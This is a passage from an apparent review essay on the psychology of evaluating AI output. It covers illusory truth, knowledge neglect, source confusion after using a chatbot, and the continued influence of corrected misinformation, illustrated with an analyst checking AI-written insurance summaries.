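Kaminska and Dixon (1997) conclude in *Is it misspelled or is it mispelled?* that a misspelling alters a person's existing memory of the word. Brown, and Jacoby and Hollingshead, thought that people keep the wrong version alongside the right one. This is the familiar dispute about whether original memories survive, and Burt and Long admit that it is difficult to devise a test that would settle it.

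Burt and Long taught 62 ten-year-olds some invented words and their meanings, then had them read half of the words in a new spelling that sounded the same. In a later dictation, the children were asked for the original spellings. Reading the new spelling made children much more likely to write it, and good spellers were the most affected. Burt and Long had predicted this on the theory that reading updates a single record of each word, because good spellers pick up more spelling from whatever they read. With real words, good spellers also start with firmer knowledge, which may be why those in Dixon's study did no worse than the others. Expert evaluators could similarly resist errors about what they know thoroughly but absorb errors about anything new unusually quickly. No spelling study has tested this with AI output.

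### Errors learned from stories

Reading errors may easily change what people know about spelling, because little else they know helps them work out that "broccoli" has two c's and one l. The size of the Pacific, by contrast, fits with maps, flight times and much else. Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, tested this better-connected kind of fact. They asked people general-knowledge questions and two weeks later gave them stories that contained errors, such as Franklin inventing the light bulb. On a later general-knowledge test, people gave errors from the stories as answers to questions they had previously got right.

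Prior knowledge did not protect people from the errors, which had the same effect on facts they had known as on facts they hadn't. Some errors affected people even when they had given the correct answer with the highest level of confidence.

This comes close to measuring drift directly. The final test covered facts about the world and didn't mention the story, so a person who answered "Franklin" wasn't simply reporting what she had read, although she may have trusted the story more than her own knowledge. Because the two-week gap came before the reading, the result doesn't show how long the errors last. It also doesn't show that people had lost the right answer, since "Franklin" may have come to mind before "Edison".

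Related experiments use questions with a mistake built in. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. As with the stop-sign question, the mistake is in a part of the sentence that nobody has to think about. People who fail to notice such a mistake become more likely to use it later when answering general-knowledge questions, even if they knew the correct fact beforehand. People who miss a mistake may also have a weaker grasp of the fact. Still, the pattern agrees with Higham and colleagues' murder-scene slide experiment, in which people who noticed a false detail remembered the original better.

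### Why repeated statements seem truer

Reading an error can also affect a person's judgement without giving her a wrong answer to remember. In the illusory truth effect, people judge a repeated statement truer than a new one. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes one of the first experiments, by Hasher and colleagues in 1977. People rated the validity of obscure statements, such as the claim that in Malaysia the wife of a man jailed for drunkenness goes to jail with him. Two and four weeks later they rated more statements, some of them repeats. They gave the repeated statements higher ratings, whether or not they were true.

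In 2010 Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies and found that repetition had a medium-sized effect on judged truth. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.50 standard deviations. When researchers compared a person's first and second ratings of the same statement, the rise was 0.39 standard deviations.

Most researchers explain this by fluency. A statement is easier to take in the second time, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. This rule of thumb is often sensible, because a true statement tends to come up more often than any particular false version of it. It fails when one source keeps making the same mistake, as a language model may.

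*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* measured how long people take to answer, and found that they read repeated questions faster and leaned towards "true" from the start. They may also have gathered evidence in the statement's favour more quickly. A rival account by Unkelbach and Rom gives fluency a smaller role. On this view, people believe a statement when it is linked to many things in their memory that agree with it, and repetition adds more links. Repeating an absurd statement should then have very little effect on belief, because the new links clash with everything else the person knows.

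If people treat ease of reading as a sign of truth, well-written prose could seem truer even on first reading, and AI output is nearly always easy to read. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments varied repetition, not the style of the statements. The experiments also differ greatly from evaluation work, because most of them repeat trivia word for word within a single session, whereas a model varies its wording and an evaluator may see its mistakes over months.

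Repetition affects more than truth ratings. *The illusory certainty* (2024) reports three data sets in which it also made people more confident in their judgements, although this effect weakened as the interval grew. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) found that it made the source of a statement seem more credible. An evaluator who keeps seeing the same claim from the same model might therefore come to trust the model more and check it less. The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories* describes research finding that people can even come to believe they knew a repeated claim all along.

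### Does knowledge or fluency come first?

For decades researchers assumed that repetition made statements more believable only when people didn't know the answer. Fazio and colleagues tested this in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015). They classified statements as known or unknown, first from published norms and then by checking each participant's own knowledge. Repetition made false statements more believable even to people who knew the correct answer. They called this failure to use relevant knowledge "knowledge neglect".

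They then compared two models of how a person might judge a statement. In the knowledge-first model, she searches her memory and uses the answer if she finds it. If she finds nothing, she goes by how easy the statement feels, and failing that she guesses. In the fluency-first model, a statement that feels easy enough gets a "true" straight away, and she searches her memory only if it doesn't. For a false statement, the chance that she wrongly says "true" is:

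knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

K is the chance that she finds the answer when she searches, F is the chance that the statement feels easy enough for her to judge it by that feeling, and G is the chance that she answers "true" when she guesses. Repeating the statement raises F.

To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, suppose people guess "true" half the time, and F is 10% for new statements and 20% for repeated ones. These are the shares of false statements they would accept.

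| How well people know the answer | Model | New statement | Repeated statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (K = 0) | Either | 55% | 60% |
| Well (K = 0.9) | Knowledge first | 5.5% | 6% |
| Well (K = 0.9) | Fluency first | 14.5% | 24% |

The models make the same predictions for statements on which people have no knowledge. Their predictions differ most for falsehoods that contradict what people know well. Repeating these does almost no harm if people draw on their knowledge first, but a lot if they rely on fluency first. The 2015 data fitted the fluency-first model better, which means that expertise does not protect evaluators from an error they have seen before.

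Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, think the comparison was unfair to the knowledge-first model. The original version of that model was based on the assumption that people recall what they know equally easily whether the statement they read is true or false. But a true statement, such as that nocturnal desert animals sleep during the day, closely matches what readers remember, which helps them recall it. The false version, that these animals sleep at night, is a weaker reminder, and readers also have to notice that it conflicts with what they remember. When Shechter and Klauer allowed for this difference, the two models explained seven older data sets about equally well.

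Shechter and Klauer then ran an experiment to distinguish between the two models. An online group of 198 people rated 60 statements for interest and afterwards judged the truth of 120, half of them repeats. The statements were either true, false but plausible, or false and so implausible that almost anyone would reject them. Repetition raised acceptance by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, but the fluency-first model did not, even after they let repetition affect the implausible statements differently from the rest.

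Their second experiment, with 126 students in Freiburg, gave less clear results. Before each statement, the students read either a helpful hint or an irrelevant one. For the false statement that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, the helpful hint was that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't. Helpful hints made the students much more accurate but didn't reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again did better than its rival, but this time neither fit the data well.

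Knowledge seems to protect people more than the 2015 paper suggested, at least when a statement flatly contradicts what they know. Repetition still made falsehoods that hardly anyone would believe seem slightly truer, but evaluators rarely need help spotting those. An AI error that gets past a competent person is usually plausible, and Shechter and Klauer found a larger effect of repetition for plausible falsehoods in their first experiment.

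Their argument about reminders may matter more to evaluators than which model is correct. An evaluator normally sees only the false version. If her employer tests her knowledge by showing her the true and false versions together and asking her to choose, she gets a reminder that she won't have at work, so she could pass the test and still miss the same error there.

Knowledge neglect is a failure to use what one knows, whereas readers of Fazio's stories learned errors from them. Someone who has learned from a story that Franklin invented the light bulb will say "Franklin" when asked who invented it. Someone who neglects her knowledge will still answer "Edison", but may miss the error in a sentence about Franklin's light bulb. Her knowledge hasn't changed, so this isn't drift, but an employer who only counts missed errors couldn't tell the difference. Asking the question directly, without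 a statement to judge, would distinguish the two cases.

### Reading to find faults

In most of this research, people read stories or rated how interesting trivia was, whereas evaluators read to find faults, which ought to help them resist the errors they read.

Extra reading time alone doesn't seem to keep people from learning a story's errors. Researchers slowed down the presentation of stories like those in the 2013 study, expecting readers to use the time to spot the errors. Readers instead repeated more of the errors on a later test, presumably because they had taken in the story more thoroughly. They learned fewer errors when they had to mark whether each sentence contained one. The researchers concluded that people accept what they read in a story unless something constantly reminds them to check it.

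The comparison suggests that how often evaluators have to make a decision matters. A rater who gives one score at the end of a two-page answer has in principle judged all of it, but she never had to stop and judge each claim. Marking claims one by one would be closer to the condition that worked, but it would take much longer, and that condition reduced the learning of errors without eliminating it.

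Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, found a similar benefit for repeated statements. When people rated the truth of each statement on first reading, as a fact-checker would, seeing it again did not make them more inclined to believe it. This held for falsehoods such as "The fastest land animal is the leopard."

Rating statements for truth protected people only when they knew something about the subject. The British Psychological Society's report on the research gives the example of a statement that the twenty-first US president was Garfield. Few people know who the twenty-first president was, and rating that sort of statement for truth did not stop it from seeming truer later. This is probably because rating a statement makes people search their memory, which helps them notice a falsehood only if they know something that conflicts with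 it; otherwise they have just read it carefully.

This explains why Hasher's participants showed the effect even though they judged validity from the first session, since few people know much about Malaysian drunkenness laws. It may also explain Dixon's results. Her students were looking for misspellings, and reading them still harmed their spelling, but she had chosen difficult words, and the students could spell fewer than 60% of the ones they hadn't just read. For the rest, they had no reliable knowledge with which to catch the mistake.

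Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, repeated the test with news headlines and 575 people. Thinking about accuracy at first reading reduced the illusory truth effect. Headlines are a better model of AI output than trivia, because readers often know something about the topic but nothing about the particular event.

An evaluator checking claims in her own field is therefore probably safer than the illusory truth experiments would suggest, because her job includes judging whether claims are true, and that step protects people. A generalist who rates answers on both pharmacology and Roman law gets much less protection from it. Many evaluators are also asked about other qualities, such as how friendly or well organised an answer is. They then read its factual claims in much the same way as experimental participants who rate trivia for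 interest. No experiment here used such evaluators, but a question about tone seems unlikely to give them the protection that a question about truth does.

Paying people to be accurate appears to be a poor substitute. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth* (2021) reports experiments in which Brashier and her colleagues offered participants a $1 bonus for accuracy, which did not remove the effect. They suspected that people had forgotten about the money, but repeated reminders in a second experiment changed nothing. People with a more analytic style of thinking did not respond better to the bonus than others. A professional evaluator has more at stake than a dollar, since her job may depend on her accuracy. But the problem seems to be that people don't notice any need to search their memory, and a larger payment wouldn't obviously change that.

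In *Judging fast and slow*, Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021) found in three experiments that time pressure did not increase the effect of repetition on judged truth. They had expected people under time pressure to rely more on fluency and less on knowledge. Together with the finding about slowed-down stories, this is some reason to doubt that more time would protect evaluators if they read in the same way as before. They would still need more time to look things up.

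Checking statements for truth can also make readers more likely to believe false ones. In *Are you sure?*, Arcos, Hausman and Storm (2023) had students learn history from short statements, hoping that uncertainty would make them think harder and remember more. In the first experiment, one group read sets of five statements, guessed which one was false, and then learned whether they had guessed correctly. A second group saw the same statements labeled true or false, and a third saw only true ones. Guessing improved memory for the true statements in only one of the three experiments. It took considerably longer than plain reading and left students more likely to think that the false statements were true.

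This conflicts less with the research on fact-checking than it seems to. The researchers had excluded history majors, so many of the students were probably guessing about things they didn't know, and rating for truth gave no protection in such cases either. In another experiment, 102 people read trivia statements three times, each labelled "true" or "false". A week later, repetition had not made the statements labelled false seem truer. A clear label at the time of reading may therefore protect readers better than a guess followed by a correction.

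The students who guessed in the history experiments were corrected, but only by being told that a statement was false. They first saw the true version in the final test, when they had to choose between it and the false one they had already read. Evaluators often work the same way. The analyst can mark a figure as wrong, send the summary back and go on to the next one without finding out the correct figure.

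## Forgetting which ideas came from the AI

An evaluator can treat a figure with caution as long as she remembers that it came from an AI. If she forgets the source, she has no particular reason to doubt the figure, and she may use it to check the next summary as if she had read it in the report. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have studied failures of source monitoring, the process of working out where a memory came from. In a few recent experiments, one of the sources is an AI.

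### How people work out where a memory came from

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the dominant framework in this research, which Johnson and Mitchell later explained in an encyclopedia entry of the same name. In this framework, a memory typically has no label giving its source, so people infer the source from whatever else comes to mind, such as what they saw, where they were, how they felt and what they were thinking. Memories of real events tend to include more sights and places, while memories of imagined events tend to include more of the effort of imagining them. Someone who can picture a number in a table will therefore conclude that she read it, and someone who remembers adding up a column will conclude that she worked it out.

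People usually judge where a memory came from quickly and without deliberating, though they may think more carefully when a mistake would be serious. In Johnson and Mitchell's example, a person vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party, but might reject the memory after recalling that Frank was out of town. When people remember too few details to identify a source, they rely on how familiar the idea seems or how easily it comes to mind. Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring*, note that people need less complete information to recognise something than to name its source. A claim can therefore seem familiar to someone who can't remember where it came from.

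According to Johnson and Mitchell, people may attribute a memory without such details to inference, general knowledge or belief. This is usually reasonable, since hardly anyone remembers learning that Paris is in France. But once an evaluator has forgotten getting a claim from an AI, the claim may feel just like the other things she knows.

People mistake where an idea came from more often when the sources are similar, when they are distracted, and when they have little time to decide. In the experiments in *Contexts of Cryptomnesia*, similarity and distraction both made people more likely to mistake other people's answers for their own. All three conditions are common in evaluation work. The analyst's branch report and the AI's summary of it are both business prose about the same quarter, she reads both on the same screen, and she has forty summaries to review.

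*Testing continuum models of psychosis* (Garrison, Moseley and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes between confusing two outside sources and confusing an outside source with one's own thoughts. The analyst makes the first mistake if she believes she read the AI's 14% in the branch report. This kind of mistake is one explanation for the misinformation effect. She makes the second if the AI told her that storms had caused the rise in claims and she later believes she worked that out herself.

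### Taking someone else's idea for one's own

People sometimes present another person's idea as their own without remembering that they heard it. Psychologists call this cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. *Claiming hidden memories as one's own ideas* (2013), a review of two decades of research, concludes that source monitoring is the most plausible explanation.

Brown and Murphy devised the usual experiment in 1989. People in a group take turns suggesting answers to a problem, and later each tries to recall only their own answers. According to Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018), participants claimed other people's ideas as their own 3 to 9% of the time. In *Eliciting cryptomnesia* (1993), people took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in puzzles, and afterwards plagiarised substantially more than Brown and Murphy's participants had. The task was also different,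 so we can't attribute the increase to the computer.

People mistake someone else's idea for their own much more often after they have worked on improving it. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, had students in groups of four think of new uses for a brick, a shoe, a paper clip and a button. Straight afterwards, the students wrote down three improvements to some of the group's ideas, rated others for how easy they were to imagine and how effective they would be, and did not see the rest again. Each of these three sets included 12 ideas from other members of the group. A week later, 27 students tried to list their own ideas. On average, they claimed 0.26 of the 12 they had not seen again, 0.50 of the 12 they had rated, and about 1.4 of the 12 they had improved. The difference between the first two figures could be due to chance.

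It made no difference whether the students had improved an idea for their own use or for an older person's. This counts against one explanation Perfect and Stark had considered, that improved ideas feel like one's own because they have become personally relevant. They think improving an idea takes much the same mental work as coming up with one, so the two leave similar traces in memory. In their earlier studies, people who improved ideas twice plagiarised up to 13 times as many ideas as usual, and the effect persisted when Perfect and Stark paid people to avoid plagiarism.

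Evaluators who only score answers do something similar to the rating task, which had little or no effect. Those who correct or rewrite answers are much more like the students who improved ideas, so they seem more likely to adopt the AI's suggestions.

People also make the opposite mistake and credit their own ideas to someone else. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, asked people who had worked in pairs to recall either their own ideas or their partner's. People more often included their own ideas in the partner's list than the partner's ideas in their own, and source errors increased with delay. They also describe an earlier experiment in which giving ideas away was the more common error when the ideas were left unchanged, and claiming them was more common when people had improved them. An evaluator who only reads AI output may therefore be at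 least as likely to credit the AI with something she already knew as to claim something the AI told her.

### The AI Memory Gap

In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of memory in 184 people in Britain and the United States, most of whom used AI at least several times a week. Each participant came up with five ideas, each a few words long, for each of eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. They came up with half of the ideas alone and half with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. They then wrote a sentence about each of the 40 ideas, again half alone and half with the chatbot. When they used the chatbot, they could paste its words and delete some of them, but could not type their own.

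About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they reported whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI, and whether they had written the sentence on their own or with AI. Fewer than 10% had guessed that the test would be about remembering their earlier work. The percentages below are the researchers' estimates from a statistical model of the answers.

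| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea's source | Right about the sentence's source | Confidence about the idea's source (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |
| Own | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| With AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |

As the last row shows, when people took an idea from the chatbot and wrote about it themselves, they later claimed the idea as their own 62.3% of the time. They were about as confident in these answers as in the others that involved AI, and their confidence barely predicted whether they were right. At the end of the study, participants overestimated how well they had done overall, by an average of 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

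Participants said they remembered working on 18% of the new sentences about problems they had never seen, and on 39% of those about problems they had worked on. The second group should have been easy to reject, because each sentence contained an invented name such as "AquaClean". Familiarity with the topic was apparently enough to make many of them feel like past work.

### How much was memory and how much was guessing

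A person can name the right source by guessing, since there are only two options. Zindulka and colleagues therefore fitted a multinomial processing tree, a model that breaks each answer into steps. First, a participant either recognises a sentence or doesn't. If she recognises it, she either remembers the source or guesses, and her guesses may lean towards "AI" or "on my own". The model estimates the probability of each step from the pattern of answers, including those for new sentences, which have no source to remember.

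By this estimate, participants recognised 86% of the old sentences. They then remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. When they had to guess, they said "AI" 43% of the time for ideas and 60% of the time for sentences, so people who had forgotten the source tended to credit themselves with the idea and the AI with the sentence. They probably remembered the sources of sentences better because the sentence was on the screen during the test and the idea was not. Many participants also said they used the writing style as a clue.

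If *s* is the chance that a person remembers the source of an idea and *g* is the chance that she guesses "AI" when she doesn't, her chances of the two errors are:

claims an AI idea as her own: (1 − *s*) × (1 − *g*) = 0.61 × 0.57 = 35%

credits her own idea to the AI: (1 − *s*) × *g* = 0.61 × 0.43 = 26%

These averages over all the ideas hide how much people's guesses depended on who had written the sentence, which we can estimate roughly from the table. When people had written the sentence themselves, they said "my idea" for 92.4% of their own ideas and 62.3% of the AI's. If they remembered the source equally often for both, and guessed the same way when they didn't, then the difference between these figures means they remembered the source of about 30% of the ideas. They guessed on the other 70%, and said "my idea" for about nine in ten of those. For sentences written with AI, the same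 calculation suggests they remembered the source of 43% of the ideas and guessed "my idea" for fewer than four in ten of the rest.

Most of the answers behind the 92.4% would have been right for anyone who assumed that the writer of a sentence had also had the idea, so the figure is not mainly a sign of good memory. The same assumption produces the 37.7%, which is well below the 50% expected from guessing. Forgetting alone can't push accuracy below chance, so something must have led people to the wrong answer. Zindulka and colleagues suggest that writing about an idea may have made people feel they had come up with it, much as improving one did in Perfect and Stark's experiments.

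They conclude that using AI impairs memory for sources. The data more firmly support the narrower conclusion that people remember little about where their ideas came from and tend to claim as their own those they have reworded. Evaluators often reword ideas when they justify a score or explain a summary to a colleague.

### Whether readers register that a text is by an AI

In that experiment, people knew when they were using the chatbot. Online readers may not notice that an AI wrote a text. *Who—or What—Told You?* (Metzger, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study at the University of Mannheim in which 101 German speakers imagined they were researching facts for a pub quiz. They read 84 trivia statements, each in a mock-up of one of six websites. Three of the sites had AI-generated content, like ChatGPT, and three had content written by people, like Wikipedia, but the researchers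 did not point out this difference. In a surprise test, participants saw the 84 statements and 42 new ones, and for each they either named the site it had come from or said it was new.

The errors show whether people remembered the type of source. Someone who has forgotten that a statement came from ChatGPT but remembers that it came from an AI will guess another AI, such as Gemini, rather than Wikipedia. Metzger and colleagues used a model similar to Zindulka's to separate this partial memory from guessing. Participants recognised the statements well, but when they didn't remember the site, their estimated chance of remembering the type of author was 0.00 for AI and 0.12 for humans.

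The estimate for AI is uncertain enough that the true value could also be about 0.12, so the study doesn't establish that people forget AI authors more readily than human ones. Participants barely remembered the individual websites either. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have ignored the sources, which is plausible for people who think they are preparing for a quiz.

Readers may miss even an explicit notice. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 383 German adults a short text on nutrition with a note underneath that ChatGPT had written it. When asked soon afterwards whether the text had named its author, only 159 (41.5%) said yes, and 135 correctly named ChatGPT or an AI. König and colleagues concede that members of an online panel may not have read carefully.

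People who talk to a chatbot rarely make this mistake. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of persuasion, 98 to 99% of participants knew afterwards that they had been talking to an AI. Nearly 98% of those who had seen a label saying so remembered it, but 29.5% of the control group, who had seen no label, also reported seeing one. They knew they had talked to a chatbot and perhaps inferred that it had been labelled, which is the kind of reconstruction that Johnson and colleagues describe.

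Evaluators resemble these participants more than the quiz researchers, because they know while they work that they are reading AI output. They are more likely to forget that a claim came from the AI later, when they remember it outside the setting where they read it.

### How a borrowed claim could affect later evaluations

Suppose an AI summary attributes a rise in claims to storms. The analyst approves the summary and explains the rise to her manager in her own words. A month later she still believes storms were responsible, but thinks she worked this out from the figures. While she remembered the source, she could have set the explanation aside as something that came from the AI. Now it is part of her reference knowledge, and if it is wrong, the AI has caused drift.

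When the same model next gives storms as the cause, its explanation seems to agree with her independent judgement. Suppose the question is simply whether storms were the cause, and the analyst and the model are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is only 1 in 82. But if her view came from the model and the model is repeating itself, their agreement is not extra evidence, and the chance of an error is still 1 in 10. She will feel much surer than she should, and will see less reason to open the branch reports.

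Source confusion could also weaken a later warning. If her employer announces that the model often invents causes, the analyst can reconsider everything she remembers learning from it. Unless the warning mentions the storm explanation specifically, she won't reconsider it, because she doesn't remember learning it from the model. She may also make the opposite error and discard something she already knew because she now thinks it came from the AI.

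These consequences are an inference. Zindulka et al. and Metzger et al. tested whether people could say where material had come from, but didn't ask anyone to find errors in AI output. A suggestion for reducing ocean plastic also isn't true or false in the way that a claim about an insurance company is. The chatbot experiment with the robbery video used false details but didn't test memory for sources.

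The effect may also be smaller in evaluators, because they have more at stake than volunteers in an online study and so may check their memories more carefully. And remembering that a claim came from an AI helps only if people treat AI claims differently, and they often don't. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 94.6% of participants who saw a label naming an AI or a human author believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how much the messages changed their views or how accurate they seemed. König and colleagues likewise found that readers who had noticed the ChatGPT note trusted the text about as much as those who hadn't. An analyst who trusts the model as much as herself might accept the storm explanation whether or not she remembered its source, though she would still be wrong to count it twice.

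An experiment could test whether source confusion weakens warnings. Evaluators would put false AI claims into their own words and, a few weeks later, say where they had learned each one. Researchers would then tell half of them that the model was unreliable. If source confusion does weaken warnings, this one should help people catch repeats of the claims they trace to the AI much more than repeats of the claims they believe are their own.

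## How errors keep their influence after correction

Suppose the analyst notices that the storm explanation for the rise in claims is wrong when she first reads it, or her employer tells her afterward. A month later, she checks a summary that recommends setting aside more money for storm damage at that branch, and the advice seems sensible to her. This would be an example of the continued influence effect.

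A correction can affect memory, belief and reasoning differently. Remembering that a summary blamed storms does the analyst no harm and could help her recognise the error next time. If she still believes the explanation, her employer can find out by asking her. But she may also reject the explanation when asked and still draw on it when she judges something related, such as the advice on storm damage, which a quiz on the facts would not reveal.

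### The warehouse fire

In 1988 Wilkes and Leatherbarrow had people read a series of reports on a fire investigation. An early report said that a closet contained cans of paint and pressurised gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. People remembered the correction when asked about it directly, but they still used the paint and gas to explain the fire more often than people who had never read about them.

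Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, wanted to know when an error gains its lasting influence. Readers might draw conclusions from the paint and gas before they see the correction, then fail to find and undo them all. If so, an immediate correction should leave much less influence, because readers would have hardly any time to draw conclusions.

Sixty-four students read 13 short messages, one to a page, without turning back. Two groups read about the paint and gas in the fifth message. One of them read the correction in the sixth message and the other in the twelfth. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty. After ten minutes on an unrelated task, the students answered factual questions and then ten inference questions, such as why an insurer might refuse a claim. The table shows averages per student.

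| When students read that the closet was empty | Answers that fitted careless storage of paint and gas | Answers that fitted other explanations, such as stored stationery | Direct references to the paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after the error | 4.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Near the end | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| From the start, with no error | 1.3 | 5.4 | 1.0 |

Correcting the error immediately did not help, so the students probably still drew on the idea of paint and gas after reading that there were none. Almost all of them remembered the correction (100% of those who read it late and 90.9% of those who read it early), and the pattern was the same when the others were excluded.

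Johnson and Seifert measured whether students remembered the correction, but not whether they accepted it. The questions were about explosions and toxic fumes, which paint and gas cylinders would explain well, so a student could reasonably have suspected that the investigator had missed something. Some answers may therefore reflect doubt about the correction rather than a failure to use it.

### How large the effect is

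Johnson and Seifert published a fuller set of experiments in 1994, one of which showed a very large effect of 1.52 standard deviations. Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, repeated that experiment online with 44 French speakers. On each of six questions, participants divided ten points among four possible answers, one of which fitted the paint and gas. Those who had read the error and its correction gave that answer an average of 21.7 of the 60 points. The control group gave it 15.8, close to the 15 it would get from an even split. The effect was 0.69 standard deviations, but with so few people the true value could plausibly lie between 0.08 and 1.29.

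In 2019, Connor Desai and Reimers gave their control group a correction without the original error, so these people learned only that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. They referred to the paint and gas as often as people who had read the error first. Connor Desai and Reimers interpreted this as continued influence, while Laurent and colleagues think it could equally mean that the correction had worked. Some answers in these experiments may come from having just read about paint and gas, whether or not the reader ever believed they were in the closet.

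In a later conference paper, Johnson and Seifert found that people used discredited information when it helped explain the event, but not when the text mentioned it only in passing.

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that correction did not entirely remove the influence of misinformation. The average remaining influence was small, with a correlation of −0.05 (about a tenth of a standard deviation), and only just reached statistical significance. Corrections usually remove most of the influence of misinformation, but they are unusually ineffective in the fire story.

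Evaluators, however, may often face conditions that make errors harder to correct. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections were less effective when people had seen the error several times, when the correction came late, or when the error came from a credible source. All three conditions apply to an analyst who learns in March that a trusted model has been repeating an error since January. Delaying the correction made no difference in the fire experiment, but the delay lasted only a few pages, and each group had just over 20 students.

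Belief responds well to correction. In *How to unring the bell*, Walter and Murphy (2018) found an average correlation of 0.35 between receiving a correction and disbelieving the error, equivalent to a difference of about three quarters of a standard deviation. The correlation was higher for misinformation invented by experimenters (0.48) than for real-world misinformation (0.14). An analyst with no stake in what caused the claims is probably more like the readers of the invented misinformation. The size of the benefit is still disputed for scientific claims. Chan and Albarracin (2025) answered criticism of their own meta-analysis on that subject in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

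The effect also depends on the kind of judgement. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) describes three experiments in which people read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them neutral. For some participants, the list included a damaging claim, such as that he had an affair with his best friend's wife, and some of these people later read a retraction. There was mixed evidence that such claims still affected people's impressions of John after a retraction. One possible reason is that an impression of John makes sense without the damaging claim, whereas an account of a fire needs a cause.

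### Failing to recall the correction or failing to rebuild the story

Psychologists have two main explanations, which could both be true. According to the first, the error and the correction are both in memory, but the error comes to mind more easily. A question about explosions automatically brings back the gas cylinders, and the reader then has to make an effort to remember that there weren't any. The students' good memory for the correction doesn't rule this out, because asking someone whether she noticed a correction reminds her of it more strongly than a question about explosions does.

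*The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence that memory explains why corrected errors keep their influence. The influence is stronger when people have read the error more often, when they are older, and when more time passes before the test. All three should make the error more familiar or the correction harder to recall. Brain-imaging studies linked continued influence to activity while people were answering questions, not while they were reading the correction. But this activity suggested that people were actively recollecting the error, which doesn't fit the idea that it simply feels familiar.

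The second explanation is that people who read a correction may never rework their whole understanding of the event. As they read the original report, they build a mental account in which the paint and gas explain the smoke and the explosions, and the correction removes only one part of it. According to Ecker and colleagues, corrections work better when they help readers notice the conflict, hold both versions in mind and connect them. One study found that corrected errors had more influence on people with less working memory, who should find these steps harder, but another study failed to replicate the result.

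Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested the second explanation more directly in *The continued influence effect and situation models*. Their 435 participants read that a waterworks had stopped taking water from a river full of dead fish. One man blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste, and another later said that there was no evidence of this. Each man was either a journalist who had reported accurately in the past or a blogger who had not. Half of the participants learned each man's background just before reading his statement, and the other half learned it afterwards. After each statement, everyone answered nine questions about how they understood the situation.

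Forty-five minutes later, participants rated several statements, including one that the company should take responsibility. Those who had known in advance who the men were blamed the company more if the accuser was a journalist, and less if the man who withdrew the accusation was a journalist. Who the men were made no difference to participants who found out afterwards. If continued influence depended only on what people recall at the test, the late information should have had some effect, because participants received it well before the ratings. Hey and colleagues think it unlikely, but possible, that participants had forgotten it by then.

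Participants' understanding of the situation just after the retraction predicted their later ratings fairly well, with a correlation of 0.57. In the half who had known about the men in advance, understanding before the retraction predicted the ratings about as strongly. Hey and colleagues infer that the retraction created a new version of events and left the old one accessible. Contrary to their expectations, they did not find this pattern in the other half. Every participant read the accusation, so the experiment explains why some people relied on it more than others, but can't show how much of its influence survived the retraction overall.

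The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the analyst fails to recall the correction, a reminder beside the new summary should help. If she never reworked her account of the quarter, the best time to give her what she needs to rework it is when she learns of the error. Catching an error herself may already prompt some of this reworking, because she has to notice the conflict to catch it. In the fire and waterworks stories, by contrast, people read the claim as part of the news and then read a correction that somebody else had written.

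### Why "wrong" works less well than the right answer

A correction works better when it gives an alternative cause. This is one of the firmest practical findings in the field, and the usual explanation is that a correction without an alternative leaves a gap in the reader's account. If she learns that paint and gas did not cause a fire but is given no other cause, she may fall back on a complete story that she knows to be wrong. In an example from Ecker and colleagues, people who thought that negligence caused a fire rely on this belief less after reading that there is evidence of arson than after reading only that there was no negligence. Even with an alternative, the original error often keeps some influence.

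Marking an answer wrong without writing the right one is a bare retraction. If the analyst only rejects the storm explanation, the rise in claims is left unexplained, and storms are still the only possible cause she has read about. If she also checks the claims file and notes that burst pipes caused most of the rise, she has another explanation, and the later advice to set aside money for storm damage should look odd to her. This is an inference, because none of these experiments tested evaluators correcting their own work, but it follows closely from the results.

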